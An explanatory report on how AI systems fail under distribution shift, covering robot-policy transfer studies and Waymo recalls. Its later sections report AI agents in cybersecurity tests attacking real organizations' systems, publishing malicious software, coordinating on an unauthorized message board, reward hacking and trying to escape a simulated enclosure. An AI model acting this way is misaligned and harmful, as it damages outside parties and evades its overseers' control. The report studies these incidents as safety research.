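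Neither study isolates the effect of the number of training sites. Closing had the fewest sites and the highest success rate, probably because it is the easiest skill. Ye and colleagues compared 500 hours of varied demonstrations with 500 hours of repetitive ones, in which people performed 70 tasks many times with similar object positions. On easy pick-and-place tasks, DreamZero's progress was 50% with the varied data and 33% with the repetitive data. This supports training on varied data, but the two datasets differed in their tasks and object positions, so the gain may not come from a larger number of places. VLAs of similar size made no progress after training on the varied data, so the benefit also depends on the method.

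### New bodies

A policy that works on one robot can fail on another because the joints, gripper or camera position differ. *H-Zero*, described earlier, gave all its robots the same action format, but Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) argue in *LAP* that a shared format is not enough. Several VLAs already command the position of the gripper instead of individual joints, yet they still fail on new arms. Zha and colleagues instead train the model to express motions in words:

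1. A program takes a short stretch of a demonstration and calculates the gripper's overall movement.
2. It writes the movement as text, such as "move forward 5 cm", in whole centimeters and degrees.
3. A vision-language model learns to predict this text from the camera images, the gripper's position and the instruction.
4. A smaller network uses the model's internal activity to learn the exact motions. Its errors do not change the vision-language model.
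5. During use, only the smaller network produces commands, because generating text would be too slow.

The aim is to keep training close to what the vision-language model has already learned, so that it retains general knowledge about scenes and directions. The resulting policy, LAP-3B, has about 3 billion parameters.

Zha and colleagues tested LAP-3B without finetuning on three robots absent from its training: a six-joint YAM arm, a seven-joint Kinova arm, and a Franka arm with a new gripper and wrist-camera position. Each robot attempted two tasks, such as sorting objects into a basket or pulling a tissue from a box, with 20 trials per task. LAP-3B succeeded in more than 50% of these 120 trials, about twice the rate of the strongest baseline. That baseline used the same network design and training data but represented actions as abstract codes instead of words, so the comparison is good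 evidence that using words helps. Five publicly released models, including π0.5-DROID, never succeeded.

The baselines failed mostly because their movements were imprecise. One baseline often overshot and grasped the tissue box instead of the tissue, and two moved toward the basket without first picking anything up. On recordings from the unseen robots, the strongest baseline's prediction error was only 11% higher than LAP-3B's, so a small difference in error at each step can accompany a large difference in completed tasks.

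The three robots differed in how new they were to the policy. DROID supplied 85% of LAP-3B's training samples, so the policy had already been trained extensively on the Franka arm and had to adapt mainly to the new gripper and camera.

*OmniAct* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave the policy a description of the robot's body. The description includes each joint's position and axis relative to each camera, its current angle and its connections to other joints. The policy outputs a movement for each joint. This makes the body an observed context, so the policy does not have to infer it from images.

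A program provided enough bodies by generating random arms with different joints, link lengths, masses and motors. It rejected arms that collided with themselves or could not reach typical grasps, which left about one candidate in 250. A planner then produced demonstrations in simulated scenes. The paper's dataset table lists 800,196 arms and 1,029,605 demonstrations, although its title gives the number of manipulators as one million.

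The main test used 2,000 simulated episodes in which both the arm and the scene were absent from training.

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| OmniAct | 63.0% |
| OmniAct, half of the training arms | 56.5% |
| OmniAct, one eighth of the training arms | 36.2% |
| OmniAct, no description of the body | 57.9% |
| OmniAct, no description and only wrist cameras | 21.1% |
| π0.5-DROID | 17.8% |

Fan and colleagues kept the same training schedule when they reduced the number of arms, so less computation does not explain the fall in performance. But each arm had only one or two demonstrations, so fewer arms also meant fewer different demonstrations, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The test arms came from the same generator as the training arms.

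The strongest baseline was a version of UMI, a method designed for data from handheld grippers, which Fan and colleagues trained on their own demonstrations. It scored 57.9%, the same as OmniAct without the description, and the single-view UMI baseline matches the 21.1%. The baselines and the reduced versions of OmniAct therefore appear to be the same models. If so, OmniAct's published lead of 5.1 points measures what the description adds rather than an advantage over an outside system.

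They also tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, on three kinds of task. It succeeded in 41.1% of episodes, compared with 64.7% for OmniAct on the same kinds of task. When allowed twice as many steps, it reached 54.8% because it kept retrying with different solutions. The published percentages imply that GPT-6 Astra was tested on only about 73 episodes.

A physical test used an OpenYAM arm with a gripper that no policy had trained with. The arm was near the edge of the training range, with a shorter reach than almost 99% of the generated arms. The task was to pick up an object and place it on a target, from 20 starting arrangements. OmniAct succeeded in 13. MolmoAct2, another VLA, in a version trained on YAM arms, succeeded in 7 and often failed when the object was behind or farther away than the container. UMI with all camera views, which lacked the description of the body,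 succeeded in none. The description added only 5 points on typical simulated arms, but this test, with one arm and one task, suggests that it may matter much more for unusual ones.

Cui and colleagues avoided much of the difficulty of moving a policy to a new robot body by keeping the same gripper and camera and changing only the arm. Their picking policy succeeded in 79% of trials on a Franka, 83% on an XArm and 70% on a UR3e, with 100 trials on each. They attribute the lowest result to the UR3e's short forward reach. A buyer whose robot has a different gripper would have to replace that gripper to use this method.

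Describing a robot in words is simpler than describing its geometry. In *Qwen-VLA* (2026), the Qwen Team trains one model on many robots and begins each instruction with the robot's name, number of arms and control frequency. In physical tests under unfamiliar conditions, the model averaged 76.9% success with ALOHA, a two-armed robot. This result is weak evidence of transfer between bodies because it comes from one robot, and a name and a few specifications provide little information about the geometry of a robot absent from training.

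### Finetuning on a new robot

More demanding tasks still require demonstrations on the new robot. Zha and colleagues finetuned LAP-3B to hang a roll of tape on a rack with the YAM arm. With 20 demonstrations, the model reached about 50% task progress over 20 trials, while the baselines needed about 2.5 times as many to match this. Grasping the tape earned half the credit, so a robot that always grasped it but never hung it would also have scored 50%.

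As in the game experiments, faster learning did not guarantee a better final result. In LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, LAP-3B reached 78% success after one pass through the finetuning data and 96.8% within six passes. The original π0.5, which was pretrained on much more data, learned more slowly but reached a slightly higher final success rate.

Ye and colleagues adapted DreamZero from the AgiBot to a two-armed YAM robot using 55 demonstrations of 11 tasks, about 30 minutes of data. They report that the adapted model could follow instructions about objects that were not in those demonstrations, such as pumpkins and teddy bears. The two robots have similar grippers, which probably made adaptation easier.

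Video of another robot or of people can also help, even without a record of motor commands. Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero further on 20 minutes of video of a YAM robot performing nine tasks that the AgiBot had not learned. The AgiBot's average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 55.4%. With 12 minutes of video of people performing them instead, it rose to 54.3%. Both gains are less than one and a half times their combined standard errors, and no control model received the same extra training without the new video.

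Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* that policies trained on several robots often do not significantly outperform policies trained only on data from the target robot. They suspected that the models fail to connect similar behavior across different bodies. They therefore trained a VLA to predict actions along with information that looks much the same for every robot: boxes around the relevant objects, a verbal description of the next motion, or the path of the gripper through the image.

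In simulated kitchens, a policy was pretrained on three robots, then learned each new robot from 50 demonstrations per task, mixed with the earlier data. Of the extra predictions the policy was trained to make, the gripper's path generally helped most. On two of the three target robots, pretraining with these predictions on 3,000 demonstrations per task from other robots often matched or beat pretraining on 900 from the target robot itself. Demonstrations from other robots were therefore useful, but each helped less than one from the target robot. The policy remained well behind on the third target robot, whose gripper was absent from the pretraining data.

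Each score came from 100 attempts with the best of three saved versions of the policy, which tends to raise all the scores somewhat.

### Simulation to hardware

A simulator never matches reality exactly. Domain randomization varies its appearance and physics at random during training, so that the real world falls within or near the range the policy has seen:

1. The developer lists properties that the simulator may get wrong, such as friction, the mass of a parcel, motor strength, lighting and camera position.
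2. For each property, the developer chooses a range around the best available estimate.
3. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws a value from every range.
4. The policy trains across all these variations, usually without access to the values.
5. The developer transfers the policy to the real robot with its weights unchanged.

An invented example shows why the width of the range of friction coefficients used in training matters. A warehouse robot must be able to stop within 1 meter. At speed v on a floor with friction coefficient μ, it needs v²/(2μg) meters, where g is 9.8 m/s². The real floor has a μ of 0.4, so the highest safe speed is 2.8 m/s. The robot can't sense friction, and collisions carry a very large penalty, so it learns the highest speed that is safe at every friction coefficient in that range.

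| Training range of μ | Learned speed | Stopping distance on the real floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 3.1 m/s | 1.25 m |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 2.4 m/s | 0.75 m |
| 0.05 to 0.7 | 1.0 m/s | 0.13 m |

The robot trained on the narrow range can't stop in time because that range leaves out the real floor. The widest range includes floors as slippery as ice, so the robot trained on it is safe but moves at about a third of the speed the real floor allows. A policy with memory could do better by braking gently once to judge the friction, much as the ForkWorld agents tested their controls. But randomization cannot protect against differences in properties that the developer did not think to vary.

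OmniAct applies the same idea to the robot's body. Its training demonstrations were all simulated, so its physical trials also test transfer to hardware. Besides the OpenYAM, Fan and colleagues tested it on a Franka arm, which was absent from its training. The table compares pick-and-place success in 474 simulated episodes and in 20 physical trials on that arm.

| Policy | Main source of robot data | Simulated Franka | Physical Franka |
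|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | Simulation | 79.3% | 14 of 20 |
| MolmoBot | Simulation | 78.9% | 8 of 20 |
| MolmoAct2 | Physical robots | 18.6% | 14 of 20 |
| π0.5 | Physical robots | 17.2% | 13 of 20 |
| DreamZero | Physical robots | 2.1% | 15 of 20 |

On hardware, OmniAct did about as well as policies trained on recordings of physical Franka arms. MolmoBot scored almost the same as OmniAct in simulation but succeeded in only 40% of physical trials, so a high simulated score does not ensure transfer. The policies trained on physical robots had to transfer in the other direction, from hardware to simulation, and they work much better on hardware than their low simulated scores suggest. This makes the earlier simulated comparison between OmniAct and π0.5 less informative. OmniAct and MolmoBot differ in both their data and their networks, so these trials do not show which difference helped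 OmniAct.

Some simulators predict physical results better. Cui and colleagues used one with simple graphics and many randomly generated scenes to find faults in their policies during development. Their picking policy succeeded in 80% of simulated trials and 83% of physical ones on the Stretch robot, while π0.5-DROID scored 21% in simulation and 25% on a physical Franka. Separately, an evaluator who did not know the simulated scores tested four versions of the picking policy on a robot, and the results closely matched the simulated ones. Four versions of one policy are not enough to show that the simulator would rank unrelated policies correctly.

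Policies can also be pretrained on simulated data and then finetuned on a real robot. Sridhar and colleagues did this with simulated demonstrations from other robot bodies. Adding extra predictions, such as the gripper's path, improved task progress by 28%.

### The same models in other laboratories

In all these studies, developers tested their own method on tasks they chose. Tests of the same model by different groups show how much the result depends on those choices. The table lists physical trials of π0.5-DROID on Franka arms.

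| Tested by | Task | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Pick up a named object | 25% of 100 |
| Fan and colleagues | Pick up an object and place it on a target | 13 of 20 |
| Ye and colleagues | 20 tasks absent from DROID | 3 of 40 |

The model did much better at picking and placing in one laboratory than at picking alone in another, even though placing adds a step. Differences in objects, cameras and time limits could contribute. A claim that a new policy is twice as good as π0.5 therefore applies only to a particular set of tests. Ye and colleagues found that DreamZero did about twice as well as π0.5 with the AgiBot, but in the Franka trials by Fan and colleagues, DreamZero succeeded 15 times and π0.5 succeeded 13 times.

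With 20 trials, chance alone can produce large differences. OmniAct's 13 successes on the OpenYAM give a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 85% for its true success rate. If OmniAct and MolmoAct2 were equally good on that arm, a gap as large as 13 to 7 would appear about 11% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 65% and 50% would require about 170 trials of each policy.

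Cui and colleagues sent their policies and instructions to the robot maker Hello Robot, the University of California, Los Angeles, and the research institute Ai2. All three got results that broadly matched the original ones. This makes it less likely that the policies worked only in one laboratory, but the evaluations were not fully independent because all three organizations have authors on the paper.

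Fan and colleagues' retest of LAP-3B is closer to an independent test, although LAP-3B was a rival to their own policy. It succeeded in 8 of 20 trials on the Franka arm and in none of 20 on the OpenYAM, where it had trouble picking up the object. They give its earlier zero-shot success rate on a closely related YAM arm as 30%. At that rate, the probability of 20 failures in a row is less than 0.1%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The OpenYAM had a different gripper from the earlier arm, and the cameras or objects may also have differed.

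## What failures of deployed agents show

Failures of deployed agents come to light one at a time, through recall notices, official investigations and company reports, whereas experimenters in a robot trial choose the conditions and count every attempt. Many of these failures involve an unusual situation, so distribution shift is an obvious possible cause. An incident alone does not show that the shift caused the failure, because the agent might have failed in an ordinary situation too.

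### When to blame distribution shift

An investigator needs to know three things:

1. The conditions in which the agent trained.
2. What had changed when it failed.
3. How the agent behaves without that change, or other evidence against the rival explanations.

Suppose the first four warehouses stocked only plastic bottles, and the picking robot breaks a glass one in the fifth. This failure meets the first two requirements. The table lists three other possible causes of the breakage and the evidence that would count against each.

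| Other possible cause | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Poor ability | The robot rarely drops plastic bottles |
| Badly specified reward | Training penalized drops as well as slow work |
| Human error | The technicians had fitted the right gripper |

Causes can also combine. If a technician loads the wrong map, the human error creates the shift, but the investigator still has to ask how much of the harm a better agent would have avoided.

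In experiments with the game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues knew every training level, moved only the coin and could compare the same agent before and after the change. Outsiders can rarely study deployed systems this way, because they don't know what the agent trained on and usually can't rerun the event.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather. Waymo then recalled 3,791 cars, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo states that on faster roads its cars may slow but not stop after they detect a flooded lane that could be impassable.

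The cars had therefore noticed the possible flood, so the defect can't be explained by a failure to recognize an unfamiliar scene. It was limited to faster roads, which suggests a cause related to speed. The road in San Antonio had a speed limit of 40 mph, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*. At that speed, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 53 meters to stop, compared with 13 meters at 20 mph. A car that detects water 30 meters ahead could therefore stop in time at 20 mph but not at 40 mph, however many floods it had encountered in training. The designers may also have programmed the cars to stop less readily on fast roads, where another car could hit them from behind.

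The case meets only the second requirement. The change is clear, but the public record does not show how many floods the software was trained on or how the same car would have responded to another obstacle at the same distance and speed. Distribution shift, late detection and a poor design choice are all plausible explanations.

Waymo's first response was to keep the cars away from flooded roads. NHTSA describes an interim remedy that tightened weather limits and updated the maps. Every affected car had received it by the day of the incident. It reduces the shift without changing what the software can do on a flooded road.

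### Closed freeways

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving. Motor1 counts at least 13 such incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Some cars had driven past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A failure to recognize the zone would fit distribution shift if the software had trained on few zones of that kind. Wrong priorities would not require any shift, since a car could choose badly between two hazards it had encountered many times.

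To separate the causes, an investigator could replay each incident in a simulator with the other hazard removed. If the car then stayed out of the zone, its priorities were probably at fault. If it still drove in, the investigator could swap the zone's cones and signs for more familiar ones and see whether that changed the result. Without such a test, the case shows only that the cars sometimes failed to handle road work, which is uncommon on any single trip but a normal part of freeway driving.

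Waymo's problem with closed freeway lanes lasted for months. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports a further recall in November, after the cars had entered closed lanes 11 times, with no final remedy ready. By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred the cars from the state's freeways, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the problem.

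### Familiar situations and new cities

Some failures occur in ordinary situations. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its cars because some that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars had begun to respond correctly, so they had probably recognized the bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) also mentions features that Waymo designed to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles. If one of those features prompted the cars to move, the cause was a conflict between two design goals.

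Every affected car had the new software by the time Waymo filed that recall. Further incidents with school buses in Austin followed on January 12 and 14. The National Transportation Safety Board has not yet determined their probable cause and is examining them together with the earlier incidents.

Moving to a new city is a more deliberate shift, because the operator knows in advance that the streets, weather and drivers will differ. By May 2026, Waymo ran commercial services in 11 US markets and gave more than half a million rides a week. The construction-zone incidents happened in Phoenix and San Francisco, where IBTimes UK reports that the service was already broadly open to the public, so the cars being new to the city is an unlikely explanation. The service was not broadly open in San Antonio, but Waymo recalled cars throughout its fleet, which suggests that it did not think the flood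 problem was specific to that city.

Ride totals do not show whether the cars' skill carries over to a new city. Testing that would require comparing crash rates per mile for the same software in old and new cities, on the same types of road and in similar weather. Even then, a higher rate in the new city could mean only that difficult situations are more common there, as with the blocked aisles in the warehouse example.

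### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

In the main incidents with language-model agents in 2026, the agents were still being tested and not yet working for customers, but they acted on the live systems of outside organizations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organizations.

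Each model had to complete a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent breaks into a practice target and retrieves a hidden piece of text. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercise. In six runs, models attacked real systems while looking for the text. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026.

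These incidents illustrate the second requirement unusually clearly, because the prompt described a different environment from the one the agent was in. Human error caused the mismatch, so in July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' goals or judgment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly blames weak control over outside test suppliers, since one firm had built all four exercises.

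Anthropic has since changed its assessment and now attributes the behavior to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing, and to recklessness, in which it keeps trying to finish a task even when that could cause harm. The new assessment is based partly on experiments that restarted a model from a point in the recorded run, with some of the evidence changed.

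The most detailed results concern Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software on a public site. Fifteen outside systems installed the software from there. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. The table shows how the model responded to different changes.

| Change to the recorded run | Result |
|---|---|
| Each piece of evidence shown on its own | Judged 79% of pieces to come from real systems, against 1% during the run |
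| Stronger signs of a real system, just before the decision to publish | Wrote that the target might be real in 88% of cases, up from about 11%, but acted outside the test environment as often as before, about 45% |
| A plain statement that the target was on the public internet | Never published the software by the original route, though 22% of runs looked for a simulated alternative |
| A reminder of the permitted targets immediately before the next action | 90% stopped at once |
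| The same reminder three turns earlier | 40% stopped at once |

Strong evidence against the false information in the prompt changed what the model wrote about its surroundings but had little effect on what it did. This suggests that the false information was not the whole cause, since the evidence should then have made the attacks less frequent. Only an unmistakable correction reliably prevented the original attack. Inability to recognize real systems does not explain the failure either, because the model could recognize them when it saw the evidence alone.

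These experiments come closer to meeting the third requirement than anything in the public record on the robotaxis. But, as Anthropic acknowledges, each restarted run contained the model's earlier behavior, so some of the later misconduct may have been a continuation of it. The reminder's effect faded within a few turns, which also suggests this.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its main mistake was believing that it had permission, while Mythos 5 mostly described real systems as simulated. The same misconfiguration made it possible for the models to do harm, but it does not explain why they behaved differently.

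Another incident suggests that the false statement about internet access was not necessary for harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and still took unauthorized actions on live systems. The exercises differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison.

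### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult cybersecurity tasks. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead, the agents set up a shared message board, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

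OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names several causes:

- Training had reinforced reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way the designers did not intend.
- Some of the test tasks appeared to have no solution, and the agents rarely gave up.
- The agents adopted goals from one another.
- The test lacked the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products.
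- Staff had noticed some of the unauthorized communication and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not understand its significance.

OpenAI had access to the training record, so this case comes closer to the first requirement. That record counts against distribution shift as the main explanation, because much of the agents' conduct in July, though more extreme, had already appeared in training. In May, agents in training left messages for one another and reached the internet. In a training run that contributed to the main model involved, unauthorized communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems both became more frequent as training went on.

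After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to break into the surrounding systems during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. The comparison changes the instructions and software together, so it does not show which of them helped. It also does not establish that the models had learned safe behavior in ordinary use and lost it in the test. They may have had the same unsafe tendency throughout, with the product's instructions and software restraining it.

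Impossible tasks were another important difference. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. An agent with a solvable task has less reason to look elsewhere for a solution. To measure the effect, OpenAI could give the same model solvable and unsolvable tasks under otherwise identical conditions.

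METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked. Many already had the correct answers but thought the program would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. The agents often recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, so misunderstanding the task can't fully explain why they joined.

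METR did not investigate how this behavior arose in training. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions apart from what the report notes.

### Reward-seeking learned in training

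If training rewards an agent for getting around its tests, the agent may do the same in a new environment. The policy has then transferred successfully, but the designers did not want the behavior it learned. The fault is in the training reward, so this is not goal misgeneralization.

Anthropic tested the idea in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, making the technical steps easy so that the result would depend on a model's willingness to attack rather than its skill. Eight ordinary Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.8, never attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking attacked in 38% of runs, with an uncertainty range of about 26% to 52%.

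The two versions of Opus 4.8 took the same test after different training, so this is good evidence that rewarding such tricks can make later attacks more likely. It does not prove that the same process caused the real incident at OpenAI, which involved another company's model and a much more complicated setting. The simulation also missed some of the risk from ordinary models, since Mythos 5 never attacked in it but had attacked real systems in another exercise.

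The evidence on Mythos 5's own training is weaker. Anthropic found biased reasoning in records of its models' reinforcement learning, but this reasoning did not become more common during training, so the environments did not appear to reward it directly. Adding environments designed to teach good conduct reduced it. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. In a separate test, models could not complete a task without probing or breaking out of a simulated enclosure. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking explains much of the difference.

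### Test scores and results in use

A good benchmark score can fail to predict results on real work even if no accident occurs. For example, an agent with high scores on programming benchmarks might do all the engineering for an open-ended research question correctly and still reach conclusions that experts in the field reject.

Benchmarks usually have answers that a program can check, while research also requires judgment about which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. Skill at engineering does not guarantee that judgment. The rejected conclusions would not show that distribution shift caused the failure, since the agent may lack the necessary judgment in familiar research areas too. Testing this would require comparing its performance on equally open-ended questions about topics that were well represented in its training.

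The benchmark can also be faulty. METR describes ExploitGym's impossible tasks as an unintended flaw, since it is not always easy to tell whether a software weakness can be exploited. If all 198 unsolved tasks are impossible, a perfect agent would score only 78%. A rise from 70% to 78% would then mean the agent had solved every remaining solvable task. A score above 78% would be evidence of cheating.

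Predicting an agent's behavior from safety tests is just as hard. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests did not lead it to expect misconduct as serious as that of Mythos 5. None of them had combined a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution with conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real. Anthropic has since built such a test, and the table shows how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system.

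| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |

Mythos 5 is clearly the worst, which fits the real incident. The percentages are probably higher than in ordinary use, because another AI system adjusted each scenario to provoke bad behavior. In every harmful run, the model also wrote, correctly this time, that at least part of its surroundings was fake, so a model that behaves badly only in simulations would get the same score as one that would do so anywhere. Robot tests had a related problem, since two policies with almost the same success rate in simulation differed considerably on a physical arm.

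### How often agents succeed, and what would have happened otherwise

Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how often the cars encountered the situation in which they failed. The 13 entries into construction zones would mean a failure rate of 1.3% if the cars had encountered 1,000 closures, and 26% if they had encountered 50. Dividing by Waymo's total number of rides would understate the rate, because most rides never come near a closed freeway.

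Anthropic's figures have the same problem. Its July review found attacks in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In the later simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of 150 runs. Many of the reviewed runs may never have offered an open connection or an impossible task, and the simulation used scenarios designed to provoke misconduct, so neither figure is the probability that the model would attack a real system if it had the opportunity in normal work.

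The known cases are also not a random sample. The first two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, which it found in August. It later extended the search to about 481 million records. A developer that searches less thoroughly would report fewer incidents, even if its agents behaved worse.

Accident reports sometimes compare a self-driving car with a human driver. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo says that the car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child considerably harder. If this is correct, it is evidence that the car was safer than a person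 in that situation. To learn whether the situation's unfamiliarity contributed to the accident, one would have to compare the car with the same car after more training on children who appear from behind parked vehicles.

A single run can also mislead about what an agent would usually do. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When researchers later restarted the model many times from the same point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of runs.
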